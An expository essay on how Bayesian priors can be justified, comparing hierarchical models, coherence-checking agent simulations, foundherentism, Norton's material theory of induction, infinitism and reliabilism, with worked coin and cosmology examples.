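Instead of switching rules on and off by hand, a Bayesian can give the rules themselves probabilities. Henderson, Goodman and colleagues (2010), in *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories*, describe science this way, using hierarchical models in which general theories set the priors for more specific ones. In their curve-fitting example, the bottom level contains particular curves, T₀. The middle level, T₁, says how complex the curves are, for instance whether they are straight lines or quadratics. The top level, T₂, says whether scientists should build curves from powers of x or from sine waves. The prior for a particular curve is then

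$$p(T_0)=\sum_{T_1,T_2}p(T_0\mid T_1)\,p(T_1\mid T_2)\,p(T_2)$$

Data bear on the upper levels only indirectly. A general theory gains probability if the specific theories it makes likely tend to predict the observations well. Henderson and colleagues generated noisy data from a cubic curve and gave the two top-level options equal priors. With only a few data points, the sine waves were more probable, but with more points the correct option became more probable.

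General knowledge can also come before specific knowledge. Henderson and colleagues report a simulation in which a program had to work out the causal links among 16 medical conditions. After 20 examples, it had largely settled on the general pattern that diseases cause symptoms, although it could not yet identify any particular link. After a few more, it used the pattern to find the particular links almost perfectly. A program with a uniform prior over all possible networks kept inferring links that did not exist, such as links from symptoms to diseases.

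For a simpler example, consider two general theories about a mint, one on which all its coins are fair and another on which each coin has its own chance of heads, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The theories start at even odds. Three coins each land heads 10 times in 20, and each result favours the first theory by 3.7 to 1, so the odds rise to about 51 to 1. These are also the prior odds that a fourth coin is fair. If the fourth lands heads 14 times in 20, the odds fall to 39 to 1.

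Someone who used all four coins to establish the rule, and then used the rule to judge the fourth coin, would count that coin's tosses twice and get 31 to 1. The difference is small here, but the same mistake is easy to make in the inflation example. A hierarchical model avoids double counting because each toss enters the calculation only once.

The hierarchy still needs a starting point. Henderson and colleagues say that the scientist must fix the top-level options and the links between levels in advance. They give the two kinds of curve equal priors because there are only two, which again relies on the principle of indifference. Someone who started at 100 to 1 against the mint making only fair coins would still be at about 2.5 to 1 against after all four coins. Henderson and colleagues argue that the top-level assumptions can be more general, and so less demanding, than those in an ordinary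 Bayesian model. That seems right, and data from many specific cases can correct a poor choice. But they grant that the method covers only new theories already implicit in the set-up. A physicist who had never thought of limiting parity to certain interactions would not have included that option.

This is a good way to justify a prior when there are many related cases to learn from, as there are with coins. It doesn't work for a measure over the universe's initial conditions, because there are no other universes to learn from.

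### Agents who distrust what does not fit

Scientists also use fit with established theory to decide which results to believe. Trpin and Justin give two examples. In 2011, the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos travelling faster than light. Most physicists suspected an error because the result conflicted with relativity, and the cause turned out to be a faulty cable connection. Robert Millikan's 1913 measurement of the electron's charge was off because he used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. But later experimenters who got better results played them down because they disagreed with his, which delayed the correction for decades.

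To find out when such caution helps, Trpin and Justin simulated agents learning the probabilities of four linked facts: whether it is cloudy, whether it rains, whether a sprinkler is on and whether the grass is wet. The agents know which facts influence which, but not how strongly. In each of 50 rounds, they receive 100 observations and calculate new probabilities. Ordinary agents always accept the new probabilities. Coherence agents compare the most probable state of the world before and after the update, and reject the update if the later state is less coherent. Trpin and Justin used three measures of coherence, including Shogenji's, and ran each setting 30 times. They scored the agents by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far an agent's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero when they match.

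When random errors corrupted 30 per cent of the readings and the agents started close to the truth, the coherence agents finished 0.59 closer to it than the ordinary agents. With 5 per cent errors and poor starting beliefs, they finished 0.08 further away. When some observations came from a source with a consistent bias, checking for coherence almost never helped and usually left the agents further from the truth, by up to 0.14. The pattern was similar over 500 rounds and in a larger network of eight facts.

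The coherence agents did better under heavy noise because they were conservative. They stayed closer to their starting beliefs, while the ordinary agents treated every corrupted reading as accurate and learned the errors along with the facts. Neither kind of agent included a probability of error in the likelihood, as a Bayesian who suspected faulty instruments would. The simulations therefore show only that checking for coherence can work better than completely trusting bad data.

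Trpin and Justin (2025), in *Coherence and Reflective Luck*, relate these results to the problem of choosing priors. They conclude that the check is especially useful to agents who start from a good position, and that it cannot show whether existing beliefs fit together because they are true or because they share a bias. This limits its value as a justification, because an agent would need to know how good the starting beliefs were to know whether to trust the check, and that was the original question about the prior.

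In a follow-up study, *Coherentist Echo Chambers*, Justin and Trpin (2025) simulated groups of ten agents who began with false beliefs that were more coherent than the truth. At first, all their information came from a source with the same false picture. That source's share fell by one percentage point each round, so all the information was accurate after round 100. Ordinary agents learned the truth, but coherence agents, on average, kept their inaccurate beliefs until the simulation ended at round 300, despite 200 rounds of accurate information. Justin and Trpin note that they deliberately made the false picture more coherent, and that a less coherent one might not have kept any agents from learning the truth.

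The agents in these simulations reject unwelcome evidence outright, whereas Jimenez and colleagues only lower a model's starting weight. If an agent had only multiplied the weight of the less coherent picture by 0.37, one round of 100 accurate observations would normally have overcome the penalty.

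## Do alternatives to the two positions do better?

Fit with established theory is a good reason for a prior only if the theory has experimental support of its own. That suggests combining foundationalism and coherentism. The philosopher Susan Haack proposed such a combination in 1993 and called it foundherentism.

### Clues and crossing entries

Norton (2020), in *Coherentism and the Material Theory of Induction*, quotes Haack's two principles. The first is that experience helps to justify beliefs about the world, but no special class of those beliefs has to be justified by experience alone. The second is that beliefs support one another in many directions, not only upwards from a base. Haack compares justification to a crossword, in which the clues correspond to experience and the completed entries to a person's other beliefs.

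Suppose a crossword has a clue for a four-letter big cat, and the solver thinks of "lion", "puma" and "lynx". Another clue is for a four-letter metal, and the solver thinks of "iron", "gold", "lead" and "zinc". The second letter of the cat is the first letter of the metal, so only "lion" and "iron" fit together. If the solver began with equal credences in the candidates for each clue, the credence in "lion" rises from 1/3 to 1 and the credence in "iron" from 1/4 to 1. The two answers support each other, and this is harmless because each also has its own clue, without which "echo" and "cave" would fit together just as well.

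A careful solver also avoids using an entry to support itself. If the solver wrote "lion" only because it fits "iron", then "lion" is not a further reason to accept "iron".

Foundherentism gives a good account of a prior learned from other coins. In its crossword analogy, each coin's tosses are like the clue to an entry, and beliefs about the mint and about particular coins support one another like crossing entries. But the crossword solver needs starting credences too, and a scientist, unlike the solver, can't rely on someone having set the puzzle so that the clues have a joint solution.

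A measure over the universe's initial conditions is more like an entry without a clue, because nobody can observe how probable a universe is. A foundherentist can reply that solvers often complete an entry from the crossing letters alone, but this works only when those letters leave one possibility. If two measures fit every observation and every accepted theory, the letters filled in so far don't distinguish them. Haack's first principle also may not apply, because it concerns beliefs about the world, not beliefs about how to reason.

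### Scores for elegance and ethics

Sahlén suggests that foundherentism suits his own proposal, a generalised form of the Bayesian evidence that scores models on more than their fit with data:

$$P(D,A,E;M)=\int \mathcal{L}(D\mid\theta;M)\,p(A\mid\theta;M)\,p(E\mid\theta;M)\,\Pi(\theta;M)\,d\theta$$

The first factor in the integral is the ordinary likelihood of the data D, and Π is the ordinary parameter prior. A stands for "aesthetics" and scores the model's mathematical structure. E stands for "ethics" and scores the range of possibilities the model allows. Sahlén says these names do not imply an artist or moral agent behind the universe. Without A and E, the formula reduces to the marginal likelihood.

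Sahlén multiplies the scores because Kevin Knuth and John Skilling showed that any score consistent with the logical order of a set of possibilities must add up over exclusive alternatives and multiply across separate domains. Their result determines how to combine the scores but not what the scores should be.

Leaving out ethics for simplicity, the formula can be rearranged as

$$\int \mathcal{L}(D\mid\theta)\,p(A\mid\theta)\,\Pi(\theta)\,d\theta=P(A;M)\int \mathcal{L}(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid A)\,d\theta$$

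The integral on the right is an ordinary marginal likelihood with a revised parameter prior, p(θ | A). The factor in front is the model's average aesthetic score, which has the same effect as changing the model prior. A Bayesian could therefore get the same result by adjusting the two priors, and would have to defend the adjustments.

For the coin with 14 heads in 20 tosses, suppose someone scores chances of heads by taste, giving 0.8 to those above ½, 0.2 to those below ½, and 0.5 to the fair coin. With a uniform prior over θ, the ratio in favour of bias rises from 1.29 to 2.0, the same as for someone with a credence of 0.8 that any bias is towards heads. The original prior still matters, because the same scores with the Jeffreys prior give a ratio of only 1.4. So the scores need a justification, and Π needs one as much as before.

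Sahlén concedes that the construction "does not remove epistemic ambiguity". He claims only that it lets scientists examine the ambiguity systematically. For example, they can calculate P(D | A; M), which measures how well the data support an aesthetic principle within a model. This is reasonable if they then apply the principle to other data. But someone who adopts the taste for high values of θ because it does well on these 14 heads, and then reports the ratio of 2.0, has fitted the prior to the same data.

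Multiplying the scores also assumes that the criteria do not overlap. Sahlén's examples, taken from the cosmologist George Ellis, include simplicity, logical tightness and connectedness to the rest of science. Sahlén notes that ordinary Bayesian comparison already rewards some kinds of simplicity, so a separate score could reward it twice. He also allows any category to be split into further scores. A model that scores 0.5 for elegance would drop to 0.25 if someone split elegance into two criteria and gave the model 0.5 on each.

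A more basic objection is that beauty and goodness may have nothing to do with truth. Sahlén says a score, like a prior, can rest on theoretical principle and experience, which is plausible for connectedness. Ellis and Jean-Philippe Uzan argued on such grounds for a version of inflation driven by the Higgs field, which physicists already had other reasons to believe in. It is much harder to see how experience could show that an ethically better model is more likely to be true.

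### Norton's facts in place of rules

Norton would look for support in facts about the subject instead of adding further scores. His material theory of induction denies that any rule of inductive inference applies everywhere, so it does not need a universal prior.

Norton (2025), in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, gives the example of Marie Curie, who inferred from one sample of radium chloride that all samples would form the same kind of crystal. Nineteenth-century chemists' discoveries about crystals justified her inference. A general rule such as "what is true of observed cases is true of all cases" would be a poor justification because it so often fails. Similarly, a pollster can use probabilities to generalise from a sample because it was drawn at random, not because probabilities can represent every kind of uncertainty.

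In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton argues that priors are "never benign". Suppose we compare one of ten simple hypotheses with one of a hundred complicated ones, and both fit the data equally well. If each group gets half the prior probability, each simple hypothesis starts with 1/20 and each complicated one with 1/200, so the odds favor the simple hypothesis by 10 to 1. If all 110 hypotheses get the same prior probability, the odds are even. Both assignments obey the probability axioms, so the preference for simplicity comes from whoever chose between them. Norton thinks only facts about the subject can justify that choice.

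Norton also argues that switching to a different calculus would not help. He shows that, in a large class of calculi, the strength of support cannot depend only on the logical relations between propositions and also stabilise as people divide the possibilities more finely, unless it ends up the same everywhere. Choosing where to stop dividing brings in an outside judgement.

The facts that justify an inference also need support, so the regress of reasons seems to return. Norton accepts that support can run in circles. For instance, archaeologists use radiocarbon dating to check dates from historical records, and they have used historical dates to check and calibrate radiocarbon dating. He compares a mature science to an arch, in which stones on each side hold up those on the other. Builders support an unfinished arch with temporary scaffolding, and scientists can similarly adopt a hypothesis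 before they have evidence for it. They must then find independent support for it or withdraw the inferences that relied on it. Ptolemy assumed that the planets' spheres were packed as tightly as possible when he estimated the distances to the planets, and his estimates failed because nobody found independent support for that assumption.

This is a sensible way to treat a prior. Someone who assumes that a mint's coins are close to fair can later test the assumption by tossing other coins.

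### When circles are harmless

Norton thinks a circle does harm in only two ways, by producing a contradiction or by leaving something undetermined. Three pairs of equations illustrate the possibilities:

- x = y + 1 and y = x + 1 contradict each other.
- x = y and y = x hold for any two equal numbers, so they determine neither.
- x = ½y + 1 and y = ½x + 1 have exactly one solution, in which both are 2.

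All three pairs are circular, but the third is harmless. Norton says scientists revise their claims to remove contradictions and look for more evidence to remedy underdetermination. If no evidence could settle a question, he usually concludes that the rival answers differ only in how they describe the facts.

He also argues that rival systems of mutually supporting claims rarely stay equally well supported for long. Evidence that favours one system gives it more facts to use in further inferences and leaves the other with fewer. This may explain why mature sciences have few serious competitors, but it could also magnify an early advantage that came from luck. The simulated agents of Justin and Trpin held on to an early false picture in a similar way. Norton's mechanism is safer only if scientists keep looking for evidence and do not reject evidence that fails to fit.

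Norton's theory allows circular support, but he distinguishes it from coherentism. Coherentists such as BonJour start with the coherence of a whole system of beliefs and derive the justification of each belief from it. Norton starts with particular inferences and the facts that license them, and any coherence of the whole results from these. He therefore doesn't need to measure the coherence of a whole science. A single coherence score for quantum mechanics would hide the fact that physicists' disagreement about what happens during a measurement hardly weakens the theory's explanation of the light that atoms emit.

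Norton's theory also concerns support between propositions, whether or not anyone believes them, so no individual scientist has to grasp a whole system of beliefs. Because he isn't committed to rejecting foundations, he can let observations enter wherever they bear on a claim. He considers the choice between foundationalism and coherentism a false dilemma, and thinks his theory is compatible with Haack's.

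The philosopher Julien Tricard objected that a proposition can give support only if it already has some, which is impossible if every proposition in the circle depends on the others for its support. Norton (2025) replied that science contains many examples of mutual support, and that he trusts these more than the general metaphysics behind the objection. His reply is persuasive about radiocarbon dating, where laboratory measurements and written records come from separate sources. But the order of support still matters there. If archaeologists used the recorded date of a tomb to calibrate the method, the method cannot then provide independent evidence for that date.

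Another reviewer, Raphael Scholl, wanted more assurance that the circles in a mature science are harmless. Norton answered that no single argument can provide it, and that scientists have to check each part. He takes long stability as strong evidence that a mature science has no unsupported assumption at its centre, because anyone who found one could make a great career out of it. This gives some reassurance about the physics of atoms, but less about the measure problem, where everyone already knows that the assumption lacks support and the difficulty is finding any.

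Thomas Kelly suggested that Norton's material theory of induction is most vulnerable where people seem to reason well without knowing any relevant local facts. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* defends Norton against one objection of this kind, from Richard Dawid. Choosing a prior over possible universes is close to such a case, and Norton's refusal to assign probabilities there leaves cosmologists without a prior. They also cannot easily treat the choice of measure as only a choice of description, because the measure affects how strongly the data support inflation, and whether inflation happened is a question of fact.

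### A chain whose beginning stops mattering

Infinitists also reject basic beliefs, but they do not allow reasons to repeat. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think no reason is beyond challenge, so stopping anywhere would be arbitrary. They also think giving a reason can improve a belief's justification even if nobody has yet defended the reason, whereas on the usual foundationalist view, reasoning only transfers justification from one belief to another.

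Aristotle objected, among other things, that a finite mind cannot produce or grasp infinitely many reasons. David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg defend a probabilistic approach to the regress in *Fading Foundations* (2017). A short calculation shows how probability helps with this objection.

Let A₀ be the claim in question, A₁ the reason for it, A₂ the reason for A₁, and so on. Suppose each claim has a probability of 0.9 if its reason is true and 0.2 if its reason is false. The law of total probability then gives

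$$P(A_k)=0.9\,P(A_{k+1})+0.2\,[1-P(A_{k+1})]=0.2+0.7\,P(A_{k+1})$$

Applying this n times gives

$$P(A_0)=0.2\,(1+0.7+\dots+0.7^{\,n-1})+0.7^{\,n}P(A_n)=\tfrac23\,(1-0.7^{\,n})+0.7^{\,n}P(A_n)$$

The influence of the starting point Aₙ is multiplied by 0.7 with each link. After ten links it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. As the chain grows, the probability of A₀ approaches ⅔, whatever the probability of Aₙ.

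| Links in the chain | P(A₀) if the starting point is false | P(A₀) if the starting point is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

So nobody has to go through infinitely many reasons. Someone who stops after ten knows the probability to within about 0.02, even with no view about the reasons further back. An endless chain of merely probable reasons doesn't drive the probability to zero here, because each claim still has a probability of 0.2 when its reason is false. The probability would fall to zero if each claim were certainly false whenever its reason was false.

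Suppose A₀ is the claim that the coin is biased. If two people accept the same ten links, but one is certain that the starting point is true and the other that it is false, their priors for bias are 0.65 and 0.68. After 14 heads in 20 tosses, with the uniform prior over θ, their credences are 0.70 and 0.73, so the arbitrary starting point has made almost no difference to their credences.

The limit, however, depends entirely on the numbers 0.9 and 0.2. It would be ⅓ if the 0.2 were 0.05, and 0.86 if it were 0.6. For a Bayesian, these conditional probabilities are part of the prior, so two people who disagree about them disagree about the prior, however long the chain is. An infinitist could say that further reasons support each conditional probability. But combining those reasons requires more conditional probabilities, and nothing guarantees that disagreement about these will fade too.

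Observed frequencies sometimes supply the numbers. If inspectors have found that 90 per cent of coins from badly adjusted presses are biased, compared with 20 per cent of coins from other presses, the first link is well supported. Cosmologists have no such frequencies for links between a general principle and the right measure over universes.

Fading also reduces the influence of good evidence. Even if the starting point is a careful observation instead of an arbitrary assumption, being certain of it adds only about 0.01 to the probability of A₀ after ten links. This is unwelcome for anyone who thinks experience should anchor beliefs.

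The same calculation works for a circle. If the tenth reason is the original claim, then P(A₁₀) equals P(A₀), and the only solution is exactly ⅔. This is the kind of harmless circle Norton describes, since the claims depend on one another and still have definite probabilities. The circle gives the same answer as the infinite chain because it uses the same conditional probabilities, so the infinitist's ban on repetition makes no difference to the number here. The circle also does nothing to justify those conditional probabilities, since the calculation starts from them.

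### Priors that are usually accurate

Reliabilists would ask whether the conditional probabilities are accurate, even if nobody can give a reason for them. Beddor's *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* applies this idea to priors. Ordinary reliabilism counts a belief as justified if it comes from a source that is usually right. A prior held before any evidence does not come from a learning process, so Beddor assesses the prior's own accuracy across situations relevantly similar to the person's own. These could be the possible worlds most like the actual one, or those where conditions for forming beliefs are normal.

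Beddor illustrates accuracy with the Brier score, which is 1 minus the squared distance between a credence and the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. If it is raining, a credence of 0.9 in rain scores 0.99 and a credence of 0.2 scores 0.36. Reliability is the average score over the relevant worlds. If it rains in half of them, the two credences average 0.59 and 0.66. In general, if a claim is true in a fraction f of the relevant worlds, a credence of c in it has an average score of

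$$R=1-f(1-f)-(c-f)^2$$

This is highest when c equals f, so the most reliable prior overall spreads credence evenly over the relevant worlds and gives none to the rest. Beddor points out that this restores a limited principle of indifference, in which facts about the person's surroundings determine which worlds to spread credence over. Beddor suggests that a prior that falls short of this ideal is still reliable enough if its score is the highest the person can achieve.

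In the mint example, the prior that matches the mint assigns a probability of 0.85 to getting between 7 and 13 heads in 20 tosses, which is how often this happens, and it scores 0.87. The uniform prior assigns a probability of ⅓ and scores 0.61. A reliabilist can therefore say that the first prior is better for these coins, even if the person using it has never heard of the mint.

Beddor judges later credences by the process that produced them. If someone starts with the most reliable prior, learns only truths, and knows exactly what they have learned, then conditionalizing is the most reliable process available. This counts against fitted priors. Suppose half the relevant coins are fair and the rest have chances of heads spread evenly from 0 to 1. After 20 tosses, someone who conditionalizes from the uniform prior has an average score of 0.84 on whether the coin is biased. Someone who always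 fits the prior for bias to the observed proportion of heads averages 0.78, only slightly better than the 0.75 they would score by ignoring the tosses and keeping a credence of one half.

Beddor also discusses a well-known kind of circular confirmation. Roxanne has never tested her car's fuel gauge. Each day she reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and counts this as a day when the gauge was right. By Saturday she believes that the gauge is reliable. Beddor argues that she should conditionalize on the readings alone, since her beliefs about the tank came from those readings and provide no further evidence.

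The readings might even count against the gauge. Suppose she initially thinks the gauge is equally likely to be accurate or stuck on "full", and that the tank has an even chance of being full each day, independently of the other days. Five readings of "full" then lower her credence that the gauge is accurate from 0.5 to 0.03. But this answer depends on her prior about gauges, which must itself be reliable.

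The main objections to reliabilism about beliefs also apply to reliabilism about priors. A person deceived by a demon has unreliable priors but seems as reasonable as we are. A helpful demon could also make absurd priors accurate, for instance by turning the moon into green cheese for someone who was always certain it was made of green cheese. Beddor mentions two replies to the first case. The deceived person may be blameless without being justified, or the worlds relevant to reliability may be the normal ones, which contain no demons. The second reply also answers the helpful demon case, but Beddor does not commit to either reply.

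A practical difficulty is that people cannot always tell whether their priors are reliable. Beddor accepts that someone with a bad prior will wrongly expect it to lead to accurate credences. One of two scientists might therefore be justified without either being able to tell which, as with a basic prior.

It is unclear what reliability would mean for a single universe. Suppose the relevant worlds are so similar to ours that they all match it on whether inflation happened. The most reliable prior for inflation is then 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Cosmologists cannot use that standard without already knowing whether inflation happened. Beddor's allowance for what a person is able to achieve makes the standard less harsh, but leaves open what credence a cosmologist should have instead.

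If the relevant worlds include universes with many different beginnings, we must decide how to count them. Beddor's main result assumes a finite number of worlds. He also describes a version that weights worlds unequally, in which the most reliable prior is the one that matches the weights. But those weights are a measure over universes, and the original problem was how to choose such a measure. With infinitely many universes, the share in which inflation happens would again depend on how one takes the limit.

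Reliability could instead belong to the method scientists use to choose priors, judged by its record in past disputes, as Jimenez and colleagues suggest for their penalty on rule-breaking models. Reliability in this sense has a clear meaning even for someone with only one universe to study, because many such disputes have occurred within that universe. But those disputes were about particles, forces and planets, and scientists settled them with data that cosmologists cannot get for the universe as a whole. To apply the record to the universe's initial conditions, a cosmologist has to assume that a method that worked for parts of the universe will also work for the whole.
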